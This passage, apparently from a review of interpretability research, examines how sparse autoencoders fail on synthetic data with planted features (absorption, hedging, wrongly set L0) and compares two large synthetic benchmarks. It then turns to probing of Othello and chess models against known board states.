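On an input with both features, the parent latent has strength $1 - \delta$ and the child latent has strength 1. The child latent adds back exactly the part of $d_1$ that the parent latent no longer supplies, so reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$. If $p_{11}$ is the probability that both features are active and $p_{10}$ the probability that only the parent is, the average L1 penalty is proportional to

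$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

With the numbers above, the average penalty when the parent is active is $1.4 - 0.4\delta$, so every small step towards absorption lowers the loss. The proof lets the child latent's decoder direction grow longer than 1, which many SAEs do not allow. The result still holds with a unit-length decoder, but the child latent then has to fire more strongly, so the average penalty falls from 1.4 to about 1.17 rather than 1.0. An L0 penalty does not fall with each small step, because the parent latent counts as active until $\delta$ reaches 1.

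To test the argument, Chanin and colleagues planted four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. One fired on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When all four fired independently, an SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly. The researchers then made one of the rare features (the child) fire only when the common one (the parent) did, keeping its overall rate at 5%. The SAE absorbed the parent into the child's latent but still represented the two independent features perfectly. Nothing else had changed, so the hierarchy must have caused the failure.

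Absorption is often partial. When the parent feature's strength varied from input to input, the absorbing latent could no longer supply exactly the right amount of it, so the parent latent fired weakly as a correction. With both features at strength 1, the parent latent's activation was 0.22, compared with 1.00 when the parent feature was active alone. When the parent feature's strength fell to 0.75, the parent latent switched off. F1 counts any activation above zero as a full detection, so it understates partial absorption.

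Absorption does not require a strict hierarchy either. When the child feature appeared with the parent 95% of the time and alone 5% of the time, the parent latent fired at only 0.67 of its normal strength on inputs with both features. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in BatchTopK SAEs, and later in every language-model SAE they tested.

When both strengths are always 1, the absorbing dictionary arguably describes the data correctly, even though it disagrees with the answer key. The same activations could come from two features that never occur together, one with direction $d_1$ and the other with direction $d_1 + d_2$, and no method can determine from the activations alone which pair the experimenter planted. This argument is weaker when the strengths of parent and child vary separately, because a single direction cannot then reproduce their combinations. Whichever description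 is correct, a parent latent that appears to mean "starts with S" but does not activate on "short" will mislead anyone who uses it as a detector.

### Hedging

Absorption requires enough latents for both features. An SAE with too few can instead blend several features into one latent, a fault that *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging. Minimizing squared error causes hedging because representing two features badly can produce a smaller error than representing one perfectly and ignoring the other.

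The simplest case is a single linear latent with no bias and two perpendicular features of strength 1. Let the first feature fire on 30% of inputs and the second on 10%, and only together with the first. If the latent has unit direction $w$, it reconstructs $x$ as $(w \cdot x)\,w$. The best $w$ is the one that maximises $w^\top M w$, where $M$ is the average of $xx^\top$:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

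The diagonal entries of $M$ are the two firing rates, and the off-diagonal entries are the rate at which the features fire together. The solution is the leading eigenvector of $M$, which is about $(0.92, 0.38)$. It mixes the two features and lies 22.5 degrees from the first. The mixture has an average squared error of about 0.059, compared with 0.1 for a latent that represents the first feature alone.

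This latent would score highly on most metrics. Its cosine similarity with the first feature is 0.92, above the thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9 that some researchers use to count a feature as recovered. It also fires exactly when the first feature is active, so its F1 is 1.

A real SAE has a bias, which can represent whatever is present on average when the latent is off. Consider a latent that fires exactly when feature 1 is active. Its best decoder direction is the difference between the average activation with feature 1 on and with feature 1 off:

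$$d_1 + \big[P(2 \text{ active} \mid 1 \text{ active}) - P(2 \text{ active} \mid 1 \text{ inactive})\big]\, d_2$$

The sign of the mixing therefore depends on whether the features tend to occur together or apart. Chanin and colleagues trained single-latent SAEs on four versions of a toy with two features, and the results agree with this formula:

| Relation between the features | Feature 2 when feature 1 is on | Feature 2 when feature 1 is off | Predicted amount of $d_2$ | What the SAE learned |
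|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | 0 | feature 1 only |
| Hierarchical | 20% | 0% | +0.2 | a positive amount of feature 2 |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | +0.1 | a positive amount, if the L1 penalty was low |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | −0.1 | a negative amount |

In the hierarchical case, the latent's cosine similarity with feature 2 was about a quarter of its similarity with feature 1. This is slightly more than the formula predicts because the encoder also mixed in feature 2, and the latent fired more strongly when both features were active. In the independent case, the bias contained feature 2 with a strength of 0.2, the feature's average value.

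A stronger L1 penalty removed hedging only for positively correlated features. In that case, a mixed latent also fires when feature 2 appears alone, and the penalty discourages these extra firings. In the other two cases, the mixture adds no firings for the penalty to discourage. A second latent solved the problem for merely correlated features, but for hierarchical features it produces absorption instead.

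Hedging therefore grows worse in narrower SAEs and absorption in wider ones. Matryoshka SAEs prevent absorption by making short runs of latents reconstruct activations on their own, but each short run is in effect a very narrow SAE and so is prone to hedging. Chanin and colleagues examined this trade-off in a toy model with one parent feature and three children, where a weight $\beta$ set how much the inner run's loss counted. The parent latent's encoder contained negative amounts of the children when $\beta = 0$, which is absorption, and positive amounts when $\beta$ was very large, which is hedging. At $\beta = 0.25$ the two errors nearly cancelled. The right weight depends on how often the features occur together, and Chanin and colleagues show that a single weight cannot always correct every feature at once.

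They also looked for hedging in SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, where the true features are unknown. They added 64 latents to a finished SAE, continued training, and measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones. If the old latents had been hedging, their decoder directions should lose the component for a feature once that feature has its own latent. The movement was largest in narrow SAEs and exceeded a baseline of random directions at every width up to 65,536 latents. This fits the toy model's prediction, but the baseline is lenient, because decoder directions may drift more along directions common in language-model activations even without hedging.

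### Setting L0 wrongly

An SAE with enough latents can still mix features if too few latents can fire at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso planted five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each was active on 40% of inputs, so an input had two active features on average. The first feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly.

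They then set L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct dictionary. The SAE moved away from it, and the four latents for the other features each acquired a positive amount of the first feature. When the researchers made the correlations negative, the latents acquired negative amounts instead. Because training started from the correct dictionary, these errors can't be explained by the SAE failing to find it.

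A larger toy had 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with about 11 active at a time. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared SAEs with three settings:

| L0 of the SAE | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 (too low) | every latent mixed several features |
| 11 (correct) | the SAE learned the true features |
| 18 (too high) | some latents mixed features, but many were correct |

With only five latents active at once for eleven active features, the SAE cannot represent every feature. A latent can reduce the resulting error by mixing in the directions of features that often occur with its own. The incentive is the same as in hedging, except that here the limit is on the number of latents active at once. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the true directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary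 is not a local minimum of the error, so training will not settle there from any starting point.

This result undermines a common way of comparing SAE designs. Researchers usually plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the design with the lower error at each L0. Below the true L0, a corrupted dictionary would have lower error than a perfect one. The features in this toy model were all perpendicular, so superposition cannot have caused the result.

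The damage from a low L0 is also hard to undo. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso lowered L0 gradually from 20 to 11 during training, the SAE learned the correct features. When they instead raised it from 2 to 11, many latents remained wrong. JumpReLU SAEs avoided this problem more easily, settling near an L0 of 11 across a wide range of sparsity penalties.

Nobody knows the true L0 for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest estimating it from the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions. Latents that mix in the same features have similar decoder directions, which raises this average. In the toy model, the average was lowest at exactly the true L0. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below roughly 200. The best latents for labelled concepts were also most accurate near that L0. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100. On one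 Gemma layer, however, the average stayed almost flat over a wide range of L0, so the method is better at ruling out very low values than at finding the best one.

### Decomposing weights instead of activations

Some methods decompose a network's weights rather than its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced one such method, *attribution-based parameter decomposition* (APD), which looks for components that add up to the original weights. Only a few components should be necessary on any one input, and each should be simple, meaning low-rank.

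Elhage and colleagues' toy network provides an answer key for this too. Take a network that represents three features as a triangle in two dimensions. Its weight matrix splits into one matrix per feature:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ 0 & 0.87 & -0.87 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.87 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & -0.5 \\ 0 & 0 & -0.87 \end{pmatrix}$$

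If only the second feature is active, the network uses only the second column, and removing the other two matrices barely changes its output. A successful method should therefore return these three matrices. APD did so with only a small error. It also found the expected components in a network that computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, and in one that spreads its representations over several layers.

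APD took a lot of compute to run and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) tests SPD, a method that needs less compute, on the same toy network. SPD builds the weights from rank-one components and learns random masks that show which of them a given input needs. In 2026 Bushnaq and colleagues extended the approach with VPD, which tests its components against deliberately chosen removals.

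These ground truths are less certain than a list of planted directions, because the experimenter knows the weights exactly but has to argue that one way of dividing them is right. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* calls its matrices only "reasonable candidates" for the true mechanisms. The toy network also suits SPD unusually well, because SPD assumes rank-one components and each correct component is a single column, which has rank one. Success on this network is therefore weaker evidence about networks whose mechanisms have a higher rank.

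Researchers decompose weights partly because interference distorts the apparent connections between features whose directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that nobody has yet tested weight-decomposition methods on a network where the real computation and the interference are both known, to see whether the methods separate the two. So far, the methods have been demonstrated on networks with up to about 100 million parameters.

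### Transformers with a built-in algorithm

The toys above represent features but compute very little with them. Gupta and colleagues (2024) addressed this with *InterpBench*, a collection of small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) that carry out known algorithms. For each algorithm, they assigned every step to particular parts of the network, such as an attention head. They then trained the network so that swapping a part's output between two inputs had the same effect as swapping the result of the corresponding step in the algorithm, and so that the remaining parts had no influence on the answer. Ordinary training methods set the weights, so they are more realistic than the weights of transformers that a compiler writes directly from a program. The answer key records which parts perform which steps, so it works well for grading methods that search for circuits.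 It is less useful for grading SAEs because it does not specify a direction for each feature.

### From a possible failure to a common one

A toy model can show that a failure is possible and why it happens, but not how often it happens in a language model. In the absorption example, the parent latent missed 40% of its feature's firings because the child was set to fire in 40% of them. In Chanin and colleagues' own toy, the child fired in 20% of the parent's firings, so full absorption there gives a recall of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89. Estimating these figures for a real model would require knowing how many of its features form hierarchies, how often they occur together and how much their strengths vary.

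Successes on toy models are just as hard to carry over to real ones, as Conjecture's first test showed. On the planted data, SAEs of different sizes learned closely matching features once both were large enough and had a suitable penalty. Conjecture's researchers hoped to use this similarity to find the right SAE settings for a language model with 31 million parameters, but there the average similarity never rose above about 0.4. They listed many possible reasons, including SAEs that were too small, insufficient training, background noise, and features that do not have a single consistent direction. Sharkey later said insufficient training was the likely cause.

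In early 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge repeated the comparison in *Minor sparse coding update*, using a far smaller language model and a toy model with eight planted features per dimension instead of two. The two models now gave much more similar results. Because both models had changed, it is unclear whether this was because the toy model was more realistic or because the smaller language model was more like a toy model.

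In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) investigated dead latents, which never fire on any input. The same SAE design has almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but more than 70% on AlphaFold3, a protein structure prediction model. They suspected that the cause was dimensions with a large and nearly constant value on every input. If one dimension is always about 1,000 and the others vary by about 1, a latent with a weight of −0.01 on the large dimension gets −10 from it, and the other dimensions can rarely add enough for the latent to fire.

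They measured the problem by a ratio $\gamma$, the size of the average activation divided by the size of the variation around it. For a newly initialised SAE tested on 100,000 inputs, they derived the share of latents that can never rise above zero:

$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At $\gamma = 1$ the share is almost zero, at $\gamma = 15$ it is about 39%, and it approaches 50% as $\gamma$ grows. In TopK SAEs, more latents die because they never rank among the $k$ largest. Results on synthetic activations with a chosen $\gamma$ closely matched the formula.

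Simon and colleagues then measured $\gamma$ in 454 combinations of real models and layers. Its rank correlation with the share of dead latents at the start of training was 0.82 for latents that never rise above zero and 0.89 for TopK SAEs. Subtracting the average activation, the remedy suggested by the toy model, reduced the share of dead latents on AlphaFold3 from 98% to under 5%. They had identified the mechanism with synthetic data, but needed real activations to find out how common the problem was.

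Absorption and hedging have no equally simple measure, because they depend on relations between features that nobody can observe directly in a language model. Small toy models also make it hard to compare SAE designs, because, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say, nearly every new design comes with its own toy model, often with fewer than ten features. Their SynthSAEBench is a shared test with thousands of features, and it includes hierarchy, correlation and superposition.

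## Large synthetic benchmarks

In February 2026, two groups tested SAEs on thousands of planted features and reached different conclusions. Korznikov and colleagues found that BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs missed more than 90% of the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that most latents of a Matryoshka SAE detected a planted feature fairly well. The two groups used different data, SAE widths and scores, which explains some but not all of the disagreement.

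### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Earlier planted tests typically had about two features per dimension. SAEs for language models often have 32 or more latents per dimension, so Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. The features fired independently, with about 20 active in each sample and strengths mostly close to 1. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the number of planted features and how many were typically active. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

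In one version of the data, every feature fired on 0.625% of samples. In the other, the rates had a long tail, as they do in real SAEs, and ranged from about 0.0003% to 6.3%.

| SAE | Features recovered, equal rates | Features recovered, long-tailed rates |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.09% (3 features) | 9% (297 features) |
| JumpReLU | 0.09% (3 features) | 7% (225 features) |
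| Matryoshka | 0.03% (1 feature) | 7–9% |

The BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs still had an explained variance of about 0.67 with equal rates and 0.71 with long-tailed ones. Good reconstruction is easy in such a crowded space. At the chance level of about 0.35, subtracting the best-matching random direction removes about 12% of an activation's squared length, and repeating the search 20 times removes roughly 90%. An ordinary SAE encoder cannot search step by step like this, but the calculation shows that 20 latents can reconstruct most of an activation without matching any of its features.

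With long-tailed firing rates, the SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most frequent features, so the percentages in the table understate the share of firings they covered. If the 9% of features that BatchTopK recovered were exactly the most frequent ones, they would account for about 60% of all firings. On the same assumption, the 43% that TopK recovered would account for about 99%.

TopK's success is hard to explain because the number of active features varied from sample to sample. This should suit BatchTopK better, since TopK must use exactly 20 latents for every sample. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's simpler selection rule may make training more stable, but they did not test this. The first version of their abstract reported that SAEs recover only 9% of true features. The conference version restricts this finding to three of the four designs.

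They also call TopK's success an artefact of the simplified data, because on Gemma-2-2B a TopK SAE scored about as well with some of its parts frozen at random values as it did when fully trained. This is weak evidence because the scores were proxy metrics. If a proxy gives similar scores to a partly random SAE and a fully trained one, it can't be used to measure how many true features the trained one found.

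### How SynthSAEBench generates an activation

The features in this first test were unrelated to one another, but SynthSAEBench adds correlation and hierarchy. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso start with 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions and use gradient descent to push them slightly apart. The absolute cosine similarity between a feature and its most similar neighbour still averages about 0.15.

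Each feature $i$ then receives a firing rate $p_i$. The rates follow a Zipfian distribution, much like word frequencies in a language, so a few features fire very often and most fire rarely. The rates range from 0.05% to 40%.

To make features fire together, the generator draws one normally distributed number $g_i$ per feature, with correlations between the numbers. Feature $i$ fires if its number exceeds a threshold set by its rate:

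$$z_i = 1 \;\text{ if }\; g_i > \Phi^{-1}(1 - p_i), \quad \text{otherwise } 0$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A feature with a rate of 5% has a threshold of 1.64, which a standard normal variable exceeds 5% of the time. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are positively correlated, they tend to exceed their thresholds on the same inputs, so the two features fire together more often than they would by chance, while their individual rates stay the same.

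A full table of correlations for 16,384 features would have more than 268 million entries. The generator instead gives each feature 25 random coefficients, and the correlation between two features is the sum of the products of their coefficients. With the benchmark's settings, a typical correlation is about 0.05, positive or negative.

A feature that fires gets a strength from a normal distribution, with negative values set to zero. The average strength falls from 5.0 for the most common features to 4.0 for the rarest, and some features vary in strength more than others.

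The hierarchy comes next. It has 128 trees, and each parent has four children, down to three levels below the root. A tree therefore contains $1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85$ features, and the trees together contain 10,880. The other 5,504 features belong to no tree. The generator applies three rules to the trees:

- A child's strength becomes zero unless its parent is active.
- If several children of the same parent would fire, the generator keeps one at random and switches off the others. This imitates categories such as "dog" and "bird", which cannot both apply to one animal.
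- The generator multiplies the child's strength by the parent's strength divided by the parent's average. A strong "dog" therefore comes with a strong "golden retriever".

The first two rules would make children too rare, so the generator raises their rates beforehand. For example, if a parent should fire on 20% of inputs and its child on 5%, the child's initial rate is 25%, because $0.20 \times 0.25 = 0.05$. A second, approximate correction makes up for losses to siblings.

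Finally, the generator sums the scaled directions and adds a small constant vector. On average, an activation has 34 active features and a length of about 28, close to the length of activations in one layer of Pythia-160M.

The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents. According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark page, the 4,096 most common features account for about 25 of the 34 features active on an average input, so even an SAE that learned all 4,096 perfectly would have no latents for the other nine or so.

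### Which SAEs scored best

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs on 200 million activations each, at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five runs per setting. They did not include plain TopK, the most successful design in the other study. The results at an L0 of 25 were:

| SAE | F1 | MCC | Uniqueness | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.88 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
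| JumpReLU | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| L1 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

The Matryoshka SAE learned the best latents but reconstructed less accurately than every design except L1. Matching Pursuit had the best reconstruction and the worst F1, so ranking these SAEs by explained variance would have put the least reliable detectors first. Repeated runs gave F1 scores within about 0.005 of each other, so the large gaps are not noise.

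The size of the Matryoshka SAE's lead depends on L0. At an L0 of 20, its F1 was 0.86 and BatchTopK's rose to 0.82, which cut the gap from 0.15 to 0.04. BatchTopK had a slightly higher MCC there, 0.753 against 0.746. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the Matryoshka SAE's losses at low L0 to latents that almost never fire, which they regard as a training problem rather than a flaw in the design.

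Raising L0 generally improves recall and lowers precision. A latent that fires more readily catches more of its feature's weak occurrences, but it also responds more often to interference from other features. For BatchTopK and JumpReLU, the best balance came at an L0 below 25, the average number of common features active on an input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this to absorption. An absorbing SAE needs fewer latents than there are active features, so a target of 25 presumably makes it fire unnecessary latents.

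The Matryoshka SAE may also have had an advantage on this benchmark. Its smallest nested group had 128 latents, the same as the number of tree roots in the data, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed a training loss to revive its dead latents. The Matryoshka SAE kept its lead when they made the trees deeper, but the data still had 128 roots. They did not report results for a version of the benchmark without trees, so it is unclear how much of the lead depends on hierarchy.

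An SAE can also learn feature directions well but detect the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made feature strengths vary more from input to input, MCC rose for every design while F1 fell. Strong firings make a direction easier to learn, but weak firings are hard to distinguish from interference. With highly variable strengths, the old L1 SAE had the best MCC of all five designs.

No SAE came close to a supervised probe. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a probe for each of the 4,096 most common features, and the probes reached an average F1 of 0.974. A one-step encoder can do everything a linear probe does, so most of the shortfall must come from what the SAE learns without labels. Part of the gap may also arise because the researchers tuned each probe's threshold to maximise F1 but counted an SAE latent as firing whenever it was above zero.

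### How Matching Pursuit gains from crowding

Matching Pursuit did badly, even though its encoder seems better because it picks latents one at a time. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the 16,384 features but varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap between features. As overlap increased, Matching Pursuit's explained variance rose while its MCC and F1 fell. Explained variance fell for every other design.

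The calculation used above for 100 dimensions suggests how this can happen. The best of 4,096 random directions removes about 1.7% of a vector's squared length in 768 dimensions and about 5% in 256. After 25 steps, a Matching Pursuit search through a random dictionary would explain roughly 35% of a random vector's squared length in 768 dimensions and more than 70% in 256. The search can therefore reconstruct more with latents unrelated to the true features as the space becomes more crowded.

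On SynthSAEBench, a stronger encoder made the features worse, even though O'Neill and colleagues had proved that a one-step encoder cannot recover every sparse code. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a simple encoder may usefully constrain training, because it gains little from directions that fit only by coincidence. They propose this as one reason ordinary SAEs are hard to beat, but they tested only one kind of stronger encoder.

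### Why the two studies disagree

BatchTopK recovered 3 of 3,200 features in one study and had an MCC of 0.76 in the other. The studies differ in at least five ways:

| | Korznikov and colleagues | SynthSAEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Active features and dimensions | 20 in 100 | 34 in 768 |
| Firing rates | equal or long-tailed | Zipfian |
| Relations between features | none | correlation and hierarchy |
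| SAE width | equal to the number of features | a quarter of the number of features |
| Main score | share of true features above 0.8 | averages over latents or matched pairs |

The datasets differ greatly in crowding. When 20 features of strength 1 are active in 100 dimensions, their combined interference along the direction of an inactive feature has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20/100} \approx 0.45$. About 40 inactive features would then appear stronger than 1, twice the number that are really active. In SynthSAEBench, the interference is about $\sqrt{34/768} \approx 0.21$ of a typical strength, and a false signal as strong as a typical firing would appear only about once in 60 inputs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions and showed that crowding affects SAEs. Neither study tested whether crowding is enough to reduce BatchTopK from an MCC of 0.76 to almost no recovery.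 It cannot be the whole explanation, because TopK recovered nearly every feature in the more crowded data.

When Korznikov and colleagues changed the firing rates from equal to long-tailed, BatchTopK's count rose from 3 features to 297, while TopK's recovery fell from 99.9% to 43%. Rarity alone does not explain why BatchTopK failed with equal rates, because the 4,096 most common features in SynthSAEBench fire on about 0.6% of inputs on average, almost the same as the 0.625% in the equal-rate data. Unequal rates may help because the most common features stand out early in training, but this is a guess.

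The effect of width is also uncertain, since neither study varied it. A narrow SAE can concentrate on common features, which should raise its scores, but narrowness also encourages hedging, which should lower them.

The choice of score can by itself change the result. A perfect SAE with 4,096 latents would recover only 25% of SynthSAEBench's features by Korznikov and colleagues' count. The threshold also matters, because if every latent had a cosine similarity of 0.76 with its feature, MCC would be 0.76 but no feature would exceed 0.8. But the scoring rule does not fully explain BatchTopK's result with equal rates. The SAE there had as many latents as there were features, so an average over latents would have left no features out.

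The revised paper by Korznikov and colleagues removes some of these differences by running their four designs on SynthSAEBench. They averaged each true feature's best cosine similarity with any latent:

| SAE | L0 of 20 | L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.31 | 0.38 |

The Matryoshka SAE came last on the benchmark where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had ranked it first. The different averages could explain the reversal if the SAEs had 4,096 latents. If a quarter of the features had a match of about 0.75 and the rest only a chance match of about 0.13, the overall average would be $0.25 \times 0.75 + 0.75 \times 0.13 \approx 0.29$, close to the scores of BatchTopK and Matryoshka at an L0 of 20.

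TopK's scores do not fit this explanation. With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, each latent would have to represent four features on average. A direction equally close to four perpendicular features has a cosine similarity of at most 0.5 with each, so the average could not go much above 0.5. If the average covered all the true features, scores of 0.64 and 0.83 imply that the TopK SAE was considerably wider. If the other SAEs were equally wide, they had enough latents to score much higher but did not use them well. The two groups may therefore have tested SAEs of different widths on the same data.

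The two teams also built their Matryoshka SAEs differently. In Korznikov and colleagues' main experiment, the smallest nested group of latents contained half of the total, compared with 128 out of 4,096 in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's. A small first group pushes the SAE to learn the general features at the top of each tree, and a group containing half the latents does this far less. This could account for part of the difference in ranking, but neither team tested it. The rankings are therefore better evidence about particular training set-ups than about Matryoshka SAEs in general.

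### Whether the SAE or the hypothesis is at fault

In SynthSAEBench, the linear representation hypothesis, that a model's features are linear directions, is true by construction, yet no SAE recovers the features perfectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore attribute SAEs' disappointing results on language models to how SAEs are designed and trained rather than to the hypothesis.

The first half of this conclusion is well supported. The probes show that the features are easy to read from the activations, so the SAEs fail at a task that is possible. But the result does not rule out the hypothesis as a source of failures on language models. Nonlinear features could cause additional failures there, and a benchmark without such features cannot measure their effect.

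At the recommended width, an SAE has room for only a quarter of the features, so training rewards hedging whatever the SAE's design. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this and treat it as part of the problem to solve, but it makes the cause of a low score harder to identify. Training the same designs with 16,384 latents would show how much of the shortfall disappears when the SAEs have enough room.

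Korznikov and colleagues' main experiment provides some of this missing evidence, because its SAEs had enough latents for every feature. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka still failed, so a shortage of latents cannot be the only problem. TopK almost completely succeeded when the features were equally common, so not all SAEs have the problem. Korznikov and colleagues expect that adding realistic dependencies between features would not improve the results, since SAEs already fail without them. But their data are simpler only in that respect and are more crowded than SynthSAEBench, so failure on them does not imply failure on data with more structure and less interference.

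Nobody knows which settings are realistic because, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note, nobody knows how many features language models have, how strongly correlated or hierarchical those features are, or how much superposition there is. Real networks may also, they add, have properties that no one has thought to model. They set the amount of overlap to roughly what they estimated for a model the size of Gemma-2-2B representing a billion features. The estimate is plausible, since the chance formula gives a nearest-neighbour similarity of about 0.13 for a billion random directions in 2,304 dimensions. But interference also depends on how many features are active at once. If an L0 of about 200 is right for Gemma-2-2B, as their earlier work suggested, the interference ratio would be $\sqrt{200/2304} \approx 0.29$, which is higher than in SynthSAEBench and lower than in Korznikov and colleagues'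 data.

The benchmark's rankings are probably more reliable than its absolute scores. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the correlations, firing rates and tree depth, the scores changed, but the Matryoshka SAE generally still had the best latents and Matching Pursuit the best reconstruction. An F1 of 0.88 therefore doesn't estimate how well a Matryoshka SAE detects a real model's features.

### Planted data as a check on new methods

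Researchers have started to test new methods on planted data before relying on their results for language models. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a single SAE on four language models at once. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share one set of latents, so a description written for a latent in one model should also apply in the others. On real models, they could measure whether the latents fired on the same text, but not whether sharing had made the SAE miss concepts that separate SAEs would have found.

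They therefore planted 512 concepts in three synthetic models with 256, 192 and 128 dimensions and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. They compared the shared latents with separate SAEs whose latents they could match freely to the concepts in each model. Requiring the same latent to represent a concept in all three models did not reduce recovery, as the ratio between the two recovery scores was 1.000. A control without sharing failed. The shared SAE also recovered the concepts better than the separate SAEs, with the largest improvement in the smallest model.

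Ognev and colleagues' check shows that their method can find shared concepts where they exist, but their planted data were much easier than the data in the two benchmarks. They had between two and four concepts per dimension, compared with 21 in SynthSAEBench and 32 in Korznikov and colleagues' data. The three models together had 576 dimensions, more than the number of concepts, so there was no superposition in the usual sense for an SAE that received all three activations at once. This may be why pooling the models helped. Ognev and colleagues also planted the same concepts in every model, and planted data cannot show whether different language models have the same concepts.

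## Chess and Othello models with a known board state

Models trained on board games can give some evidence of how a network arranges the features it learns for itself, which planted data cannot, because these models learn their features in ordinary training. The rules of the game still provide the exact board state to grade those features against.

### Evidence that the models track the board

Most of this work uses Othello-GPT, a model that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained in *Emergent World Representations*. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers and 512-dimensional activations. It was trained only to predict the next move in 20 million games of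 random legal moves, each written as a list of the squares played. The training data did not include the board or the rules.

On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games cannot explain this, because Li and colleagues trained another copy after leaving out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

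Whether a move is legal depends on the discs already on the board, so the model probably keeps track of them. To check, Li and colleagues trained nonlinear probes to predict the state of each square from the activations. The best probes misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with roughly 25% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The researchers then edited the activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, whereas they would have contained 2.72 if the edit had not changed them. The model therefore uses the information that the probe reads.

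The chess model has the same architecture but was trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. Its input is each game written as a string of characters, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3". As with Othello, probes can recover the board from its activations.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly, because their linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares, not much better than the 27–29% for an untrained network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same model but labelled pieces as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours" (belonging to the opponent) instead of black or white. The best linear probe's accuracy rose from 75.0% to 99.6%.

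A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let $c$ be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, let $m$ be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let $t$ be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Then

$$c = m \, t$$

Suppose the activations contain one direction for $m$ and another for $t$. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of them, but the colour $c$ is their product. If the players move equally often and own about equally many discs, neither $m$ nor $t$ correlates with $c$, so the linear probe predicts the colour no better than guessing. A nonlinear probe can compute the product.

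Even the 75% overstates what the black/white probe had learned. On average over a game, about 47% of squares are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square but assigned disc colours at random would be right about 73% of the time.

The wrong labels can halve a perfect SAE's F1 score. Suppose a latent fires exactly when the disc on F3 belongs to the player about to move. Its F1 is 1 as a detector of "mine on F3", but 0.5 as a detector of "black on F3", because only half of its firings are correct and it misses half of the black discs. The labels also affected a much broader claim. Nanda recalls in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the original result at first looked like significant evidence for a nonlinear representation.

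Two further findings support the mine/yours key. Nanda and colleagues changed the model's predictions by adding a single vector at each layer to push a square towards "mine" or "yours". These edits left an average of 0.10 errors, slightly fewer than Li and colleagues' more complicated edits. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found the same linear representation in an Othello model they trained themselves.

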